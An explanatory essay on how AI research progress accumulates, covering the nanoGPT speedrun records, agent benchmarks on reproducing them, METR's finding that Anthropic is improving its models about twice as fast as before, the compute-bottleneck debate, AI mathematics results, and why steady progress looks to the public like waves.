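Entrants in the nanoGPT speedrun publish their code with each record, so the contest shows how a long series of combinations adds up. In the main division, they race to train a model with 124 million active parameters to a fixed loss on web text, using eight H100 GPUs. According to a copy of the contest's documentation on ecosyste.ms, the starting time was 45 minutes, set by a May 2024 program from a project by Karpathy.

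By January 2025 the record time was 3 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it stayed near that level until July and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, about one-nineteenth of the starting time. An undated, AI-written summary of the contest's code, *NanoGPT Speedrun*, puts a later record below 90 seconds.

The contest's record list makes it possible to compare some of the larger steps:

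| Change | Time before and after, in minutes | Speed-up | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position codes and a better learning rate | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 | Known since 2021 |
| The Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 | New, October 2024 |
| Improvements to Muon | 24.9 to 22.3 | 1.12 | New |
| Squared ReLUs, normalised queries and keys, and smaller changes | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 | Mostly known since 2020–2021 |
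| Longer passages of text, using new attention software | 7.2 to 5.0 | 1.43 | Software released in 2024 for general use |

Muon is the clearest new technique in the contest. Common optimizers (rules for adjusting parameters), such as AdamW, scale the adjustment of each parameter separately. Muon treats each table of parameters as a unit. It averages recent adjustments to the table, then reshapes the average so that no single direction of change dominates. The average can be written as *USV*ᵀ, where *S* holds the strength of each direction, and Muon replaces it with approximately *UV*ᵀ.

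Even Muon uses older methods. Averaging recent adjustments dates from the 1960s, the fast approximation of *UV*ᵀ comes from numerical mathematics, and an optimizer from 2018 was designed for a similar purpose but needed more computation. But nobody had a working version that needed little computation before the speedrun.

On a logarithmic scale, the two Muon steps account for about an eighth of the improvement from 45 minutes to 3. That share is approximate because each change's value depends on what entrants had already added, and they tuned many later tricks to work with Muon. Still, most of the improvement came from known methods, better settings and software that suited the chips. Together, the records made training 15 times as fast in less than eight months, though no single step in the table made it even 1.5 times as fast.

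Many of the tricks that cut the time to 2 minutes and 20 seconds appear only in the contest's code. Some may be small new techniques, so a history based only on research papers would miss them.

#### How well AI agents do at it

The contest is also a convenient test of whether AI can do this kind of research. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the records into 19 tasks. In each, an agent received the previous record's code and had to match the next improvement, either without help or with hints ranging from pseudocode to a description like a research paper. The models of the time struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints.

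The AI company Prime Intellect later let agents search for improvements themselves, and released logs of about 10,000 training runs. The agents were very good at testing optimizers, adjusting settings and combining methods. They struggled to come up with new ideas, and needed new records set by humans to keep improving. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped when it was supposed to continue, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same settings.

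Agents like these fit the recombination account well. They can run many tests, but on this evidence they get stuck once they have combined the available parts. The result is specific to the models Prime Intellect used, and similar limits have not lasted long.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much more a newer model helps people with similar work. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The experiment was a pilot on one well-defined task, and it did not compare working with AI to working without it.

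### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Speeding up a script does not prove that a company can build better models faster. METR looked for evidence of faster model improvement at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

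Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared growth in the index since October 2025 with growth in the preceding period:

| Analysis | Speed relative to earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

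METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate for all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

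Outsiders cannot fully check these findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The public measure covers only well-specified tasks, and models already score near the top of many of the benchmarks.

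METR disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that how progress looks depends on which models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included, and that progress then looks faster overall. A jump in the public record can therefore result from which models a company chooses to release.

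### Does testing need computing power that AI cannot supply?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. This is a much larger change than METR found in progress. Code is a poor measure of research, which could explain the gap, but the gap would also appear if something other than writing code, most obviously computing power for experiments, were holding progress back.

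Scale-dependent improvements make this problem worse. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has 10^25 FLOP for experiments. That is enough for a million runs of 10^19 FLOP, but only ten of 10^24. If a method shows its value only in the larger runs, the company can test at most ten such methods. An AI system that proposes a thousand more doesn't help unless it can also identify the best ten.

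Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to estimate how much AI must be helping. She assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*:

rate of finding better methods ∝ *L*^0.5 × *C*^0.5

Total progress also depends on training compute, which was not growing any faster. Cotra therefore estimates that doubling total progress would require finding better methods two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much research work if *C* stays fixed.

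She then raises her estimate to about 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes a company survey of this kind for "mostly capturing vibes" and not corresponding clearly to any definition of speed-up.

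In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) questions how much of the acceleration is due to AI. He uses a similar equation, with exponents of 0.55 for research work and 0.45 for experimental compute. He argues that if AI made researchers eight times as productive, Anthropic would have a strong reason to give them about eight times as much compute, since each input is more useful when the company has more of the other. AI would then account for 55% of the combined effect and the extra compute for 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the acceleration.

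METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because the compute used for final models is separate from the compute used to test ideas. However, Tadepalli's figure depends on how much experimental compute Anthropic added. If an eightfold rise in productivity led to only a 2.8-fold rise in compute, his equation would give AI about 57%.

The dispute is also partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more experimental compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI also indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because if extra compute accounts for nearly half of the acceleration, progress could slow when companies run short of chips or money, however good their AI researchers become.

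#### Replies to the compute argument

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant evidence because METR saw inside Anthropic, but Anthropic removed the details, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expected AI to need less compute or Anthropic to buy more.

AI can also reduce the compute each test needs. A research group that trains small models 19 times as fast, as in the speedrun, can run 19 times as many of those experiments on the same chips in the same time. AlphaEvolve had a similar effect at Google, but its gains of 0.7% more computing capacity and 1% less training time are small compared with the capacity that companies already add by buying hardware.

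Small experiments may also reveal more than the argument assumes. The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues could measure that growth in very small training runs. By testing a new method and an older one at several small sizes and comparing how quickly they improve, researchers can sometimes tell that the new method will become more valuable at larger scale. Muon also came from small experiments, in training runs that took minutes, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI later reported that it roughly halved the compute needed to train much larger models.

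This reply has limits. Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance that the transformer would win, and their estimate of its value at large scale varied about 70-fold when they changed the slopes modestly. Small runs can produce a good list of candidates, but deciding between them still takes a large run. Anthropic accepts this in its forecast that the trend leads to AI systems that build their successors if it goes far enough and developers have "enough compute".

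### Faster progress does not have to mean larger jumps

Automatic testing should shrink the jumps that come from delayed combinations. In the earlier example, a combination went untried for six years and then produced a jump worth 18 years of progress. If an AI system had found it after six months, the jump would have been worth only a year and a half. Progress would have been faster overall, with a smaller break in the trend.

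This applies only to combinations that somebody could have tested earlier. If a system is useless until its last part works, easier testing will not make it useful sooner unless AI also improves that part. AI-assisted research could produce larger jumps if it suddenly supplied a missing part, or if companies used their best models internally for a long time before releasing them.

### Does AI only recombine?

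The speedrun results suggest that AI agents are better at combining methods than at inventing them. Mathematics provides the best evidence that this is not a permanent limit.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as part of a large release of mathematical results. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answers that standard methods give is about as hard as finding exact answers. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", in messages that Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse*.

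A code here is a way of writing a possible answer as a long string of symbols so that a test can detect a false answer by looking at a few positions. Earlier proofs about approximate answers used the "long code" and later the "short code". Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof used neither, and described its code as a "crazy recursive construction". The proof still follows the established strategy of pairing a code with a test that uses random noise, so it seems to use a new code in a known kind of argument.

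Moshkovitz is well qualified to recognise a new construction, but she wrote on the evening of the release, before people had understood the proof. She found the paper extremely hard to read, with confusing references to earlier work. Someone may still find a precursor to the code. A computer-checked version of the proof shows that it is correct, but not that its ideas are new.

Other results in the release vary in how new they seem. Aaronson says a faster method for multiplying tables of numbers takes "a completely different approach" from earlier ones. Its running time grows as *n*^2.25 for tables with *n* rows and columns, compared with about *n*^2.37 before. AlphaEvolve's best-known result on the same problem was a much more modest improvement, multiplying two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which gives about *n*^2.79 when applied repeatedly.

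By contrast, Aaronson says that many of his colleagues had been getting close to one of the other results, a limit on what certain simple quantum circuits can compute. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when rumours of the AI proof spread. Existing methods were probably enough to solve at least some of these problems.

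Whether these results contain new techniques or only unexpected combinations of known ones depends partly on how finely one divides them, as it does with people's inventions. But if Moshkovitz is right about the code, AI can do more than rearrange what people have already made, on any reasonable way of dividing a proof.

Success in mathematics may not carry over fully to AI research. Checking a formal proof by computer costs far less than training a large model, so an AI system can try many strange constructions and discard those that fail. Testing a strange idea for training a frontier model may require a run that costs millions of dollars.

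## Why steady progress is seen as a series of waves

Amodei thinks that AI improves fairly smoothly, while the public notices it in bursts. He discussed this with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein in *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (April 2024). In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that every few months people decide either that AI has hit a wall or that some breakthrough will change everything, while the models' abilities keep rising steadily. Kahn reviews the essay in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026).

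If Amodei is right, waves of excitement and disappointment are poor evidence that progress has sped up or slowed. But he runs a company that raises money on the expectation of further progress, and his hypothesis makes it easy to explain away any real pause. Testing it requires measuring attention and capability separately at the same dates.

### How a smooth curve can look like steps

Companies release models at intervals, and the longer the interval, the more steady progress looks to customers like a series of leaps. Suppose two companies' best models both double in capability every seven months. If one company releases a model every year, each release is 3.3 times as capable as the last. If the other releases one every three months, each is only 1.35 times as capable as the last.

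People also notice a tool mainly when it becomes useful to them. Suppose a tool's quality rises by one point a year, and each person starts using it once it is good enough for their work. If the quality people need follows a bell curve with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 1, then 2% of people use the tool at 8 points, 16% at 9 and 50% at 10. The same one-point improvement adds 14% of people one year and 34% the next.

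Adoption also depends on institutions. Amodei told Patel that individual developers and young companies start using a new coding product many months before a large food company does, because its lawyers and security staff have to approve the product first. These delays spread adoption out, which should flatten the wave. Adoption is most likely to surge when millions of people can try something for free on the same day.

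The forerunners of a breakthrough get little coverage. The historian Thomas Haigh gives an example in *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, drawing on a book by the journalist Cade Metz. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students began applying neural networks to speech recognition at Microsoft, and within months they matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Another of Hinton's students took the method to Google, which soon used it in Android phones. Speech recognition on the phones improved, but their owners heard little about neural networks.

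A single demonstration can also represent years of work. IBM started building its question-answering system Watson around 2005, and most people first heard of it in 2011, when it beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Other demonstrations make a program seem more capable than it is. SHRDLU, a program from 1971, held an impressive typed conversation about a simulated table of toy blocks. Its creator, Terry Winograd, later said he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program never worked reliably even within its tiny world, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

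Finally, people stop calling a task AI once computers can do it. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* quotes computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Researchers and companies add to this by renaming their work. After the 1980s, businesses kept using programs built from expert rules but called them "business logic", and neural network researchers preferred to say "machine learning". When successes go by other names, AI appears to produce mostly failures until the next surprise.

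### ChatGPT, late 2022

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that a set of news sites published an average of 132 articles a month about AI before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month after it. Coverage rose about threefold at BuzzFeed, more than sixfold at Forbes, which had covered AI the most beforehand, and about tenfold at five Indian sites that had published very little about AI. Google searches also jumped after the release.

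Measured capability did not jump comparably that month. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI reported 70% for GPT-3.5, the model series behind ChatGPT. Google had reported 75% for Flan-PaLM in October 2022, but the public could not use that model. The history of ChatGPT's parts suggests that the main change in November was that anyone could now talk to such a model.

Attention then kept rising while the product stayed much the same. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counts 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023, 3.6 times as many. Some of the February headlines were about Microsoft's relaunch of its search engine Bing with an OpenAI model. But much of the growth probably came from people telling each other about ChatGPT and editors responding to that interest.

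This episode best fits Amodei's hypothesis. Its effect also depended on the kind of ability involved. People have long tended to see intelligence in anything that converses. In the 1960s, ELIZA, a very simple program that turned users' own words into questions, drew such strong reactions that its creator was shocked. An equally large advance in predicting protein shapes would not have had the same effect.

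### DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's shares, January 2025

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's share price fell 17% in one day, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that if a Chinese company could build such a model cheaply, AI developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

R1 scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics problems, so it did not raise the highest level of performance. The low cost was already public, because DeepSeek had released the underlying model, V3, in late December with an estimate of under $6 million for its final training run. DeepSeek had also previewed a reasoning model in November. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that V3 was the real innovation and should have attracted attention a month earlier. He was writing about a competitor, but the dates support his argument.

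In January, DeepSeek gave the public something new, a free app with a reasoning model whose steps users could read. Within days it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The market reaction therefore fits the pattern in which people overlook an early advance until a later product makes them notice it.

A share price is a poor measure of beliefs about capability, though. Nvidia's fall in January mainly reflected changed opinions about costs and competition. Cheaper training could reduce spending on chips, or it could increase spending by making more uses of AI worthwhile. In July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion, so investors had evidently stopped worrying about lower spending, at least for a while.

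### The disappointment over GPT-5, August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, many users were disappointed. ChatGPT was supposed to send hard questions to a stronger version of the model automatically, but this failed for part of the first day, which made the answers worse. OpenAI had also removed the older model GPT-4o, which many people liked, and soon restored it for paying customers. Some commentators took the reaction as a sign that progress was running out.

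METR's measurements did not show a slowdown. On the seven-month doubling trend, the longest time horizon should have reached about 1 hour and 40 minutes by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes, which was about three months ahead of the trend.

The name GPT-5 probably led people to expect a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By METR's estimates, GPT-5's horizon was about 25 times as long as GPT-4's. But OpenAI had released several models in between, and GPT-5's horizon was only about 50% longer than that of o3, which was less than four months old. The improvement would have seemed large only to users who had skipped the intermediate models.

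Users had some reason to be disappointed with GPT-5. They judged it on tone, reliability and convenience, which METR does not measure, and it was worse on some of these at first. But if they inferred from the poor launch that models had stopped improving, they were mistaken. By January 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours, more than twice that of GPT-5.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts, October 2026

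OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), they fall into 372 groups and come from a model that was given about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to about one problem, the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Publishing one group a day would have taken about a year. Because OpenAI released them together, many separate results appeared as one event.

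Many of the people most surprised this time were professional mathematicians, whereas in the other three episodes specialists were generally less surprised than the public. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) opens with a mathematician saying that a person who had done this would win "an instant Fields Medal". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had considered one of the results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction".

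Another reaction in the same collection shows that a surprising result can draw heavily on earlier work. Roman Sauer had a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. The trick and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered extremely different. He was stunned by the solutions and called them "deeply creative", although he already knew one of their main ingredients well.

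It is unclear how much of a jump in capability the release was. AI was already improving rapidly at mathematics, having narrowly missed a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and reached one in 2025. But Olympiad problems have known solutions, and there was no established yearly measure of success on open problems. OpenAI could provide one by testing its earlier models on the same 4,000 problems. If successive models solved, say, 1%, 3% and then 9%, the release continued a fast trend, whereas if they all solved almost none, it was closer to a sudden jump.

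Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports both results. The close timing suggests that the ability was spreading across the leading developers and did not depend on one company's secret.

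Polls published around this time are easy to misread. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on 8 October that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the poll's headline figure. The article came out two days after OpenAI's release, but the survey dates from September.

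Other polls confirm that concern was already high, so the mathematics had not caused it. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a survey of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

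### Booms and winters

Histories of AI usually describe two "winters", periods when money and interest disappeared. The first supposedly ran from 1974 to 1980, after the mathematician James Lighthill criticized the field in a 1973 report to the British government. Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, disputes this. Membership in the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Books also mentioned AI more often as the 1970s went on.

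Haigh suggests that the story of a first winter reflects the experience of a few elite laboratories. They depended on generous funding from the US military, and their members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. His figures for society membership show that a widely repeated account of a slump can be wrong about something as basic as whether the field was growing, although membership does not measure technical progress.

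The slump that began in the late 1980s was real. In the boom before it, companies bought expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker DEC said two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. The market collapsed, and researchers began avoiding the label "AI".

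In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured attitudes to AI in the news using more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They selected over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three people to rate each one. Worry about a lack of progress peaked in 1988, but optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

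Their results and Haigh's disagree about when interest was lowest:

| Measure of interest | High point before the slump | Lowest point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of New York Times articles that discuss AI | Before the 1987 downturn | 1995 | Sharp rise from late 2009 |
| Attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | About 1999 | Complete by the early 2010s |
| Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in books | Late 1980s | After 2010 | During the 2010s |

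Books take years to write, which may explain why they were last. Anyone who dates a wave by a single measure could therefore be off by a decade. The newspaper's renewed interest began about three years before AlexNet, so AlexNet cannot have started it. Fast and Horvitz do not know the cause, but mention the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a 2009 meeting of AI researchers.

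Speech recognition is a useful test of the smooth-process hypothesis because it improved throughout the slump. In 1984 IBM could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but each sentence took a mainframe a whole night. By the late 1990s, home computers could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be useful. Neural networks that read handwritten digits went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. Expert systems, by contrast, never became the general technology that their supporters had promised. The smooth-process hypothesis therefore describes the methods that eventually succeeded much better than those that received heavy newspaper coverage in the 1980s.

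### Some waves are real

Attention to AI can change the pace of progress because it affects funding. In the 1980s boom, new companies formed almost every week, and governments in the United States, Britain and Europe started large programmes. In the slump that followed, grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers. After 2012, excitement about neural networks brought in billions of dollars. Larger training runs account for much of the measured progress, so an investment boom that begins with a change of mood can lead to better models.

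Measured progress also sped up between 2024 and 2026. The time horizons METR measures now double about every 3.6 months instead of every seven, and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. These findings count against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which the pace never changes, but are compatible with a looser one in which the pace changes over a year or more while opinion changes in days.

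A different objection is that the public may be noticing real limits that benchmarks miss. In their 2026 interview, Patel argued to Amodei that an AI system should be much easier to bring in than a new employee, because it can read all of a company's documents in minutes and the company can copy one that works well as often as it likes. If companies still hesitate, Patel said, the most likely reason is that the models cannot yet do the job, and blaming slow adoption is "cope".

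Amodei replied that even a product as easy to install as Anthropic's Claude Code spreads more slowly in large companies than among individual developers. He described two fast exponential curves, one for capability and a later one for use. His evidence for the second was Anthropic's revenue, which rose from nothing to about $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Growth stayed close to tenfold in 2025, the year of the DeepSeek shock and the disappointment over GPT-5.

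That is good evidence that buyers did not follow the public mood, but it comes from one company, which may have taken customers from its rivals. Yearly totals can also hide a pause of several months. Patel's objection is strongest for jobs that involve a lot of background knowledge and unclear goals, which METR's tasks mostly leave out.

### Telling a wave of attention from a change of pace

A single release cannot show that the pace of progress has changed, because pace is the slope of a trend over time. Suppose progress switches from doubling every seven months to doubling every 3.6 months. After three months, the new trend is only 1.3 times as high as the old one would have been, and it takes more than seven months to be twice as high. Since estimates for individual models can easily be wrong by a factor of two, observers usually need several models over most of a year to tell the difference,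 which is much longer than news coverage of AI took to rise sixfold.

Observers can choose a measure before the event, so that they don't just pick the one that moved, and check whether earlier systems had already come close, as V3 had before R1. They can also compare a model with both its immediate predecessor and one from a few years earlier, which would have prevented much of the confusion over GPT-5. Finally, they can ask when the developer first had an ability, which may be months before the public heard of it. Outsiders rarely know that date, so even a careful observer may mistake a delayed release for a sudden advance.

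A wave can be mostly a surge in attention, as in late 2022, when attention multiplied but measured capability hardly changed. Whatever the public mood, the pace of progress has changed if later models keep performing above the old trend, as they did in 2026.

### What governments do during a wave

Governments often act soon after a surge of attention. In the early 1980s, Japan announced an ambitious computing project, and the Stanford researcher Edward Feigenbaum successfully campaigned to present it as a major economic threat to the United States. In 1983, the US military's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress direct military uses such as self-driving vehicles. According to Haigh, DARPA assumed that existing methods in language, vision and expert systems would work on a large scale once computers were faster. DARPA abandoned the flagship vehicle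 at the end of 1987, but later self-driving research built on the project's work at Carnegie Mellon University.

The surge of attention to ChatGPT similarly sped up and strengthened work on European law that had already begun. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. National governments had started drafting such rules before ChatGPT came out, but in 2023 the European Parliament added much more detailed duties for the developers of these models.

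Disappointment can make people dismiss a method for too long. After critics showed in 1969 what the simplest neural networks could not do, the subject largely disappeared from the main AI textbooks. One from 1983 dismissed it in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to train a random network had met "any degree of success". In 1986, Hinton and two colleagues published the paper that popularised backpropagation, but most AI departments still gave neural networks little attention until the 2010s.

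A milder version followed the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Within days, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff had proved wrong, because the leading companies' models were performing at about the same level. That was a fair description of the models at the time, but weaker evidence about future progress. Fifteen months later, METR reported that AI was already speeding up the development of new models at Anthropic.
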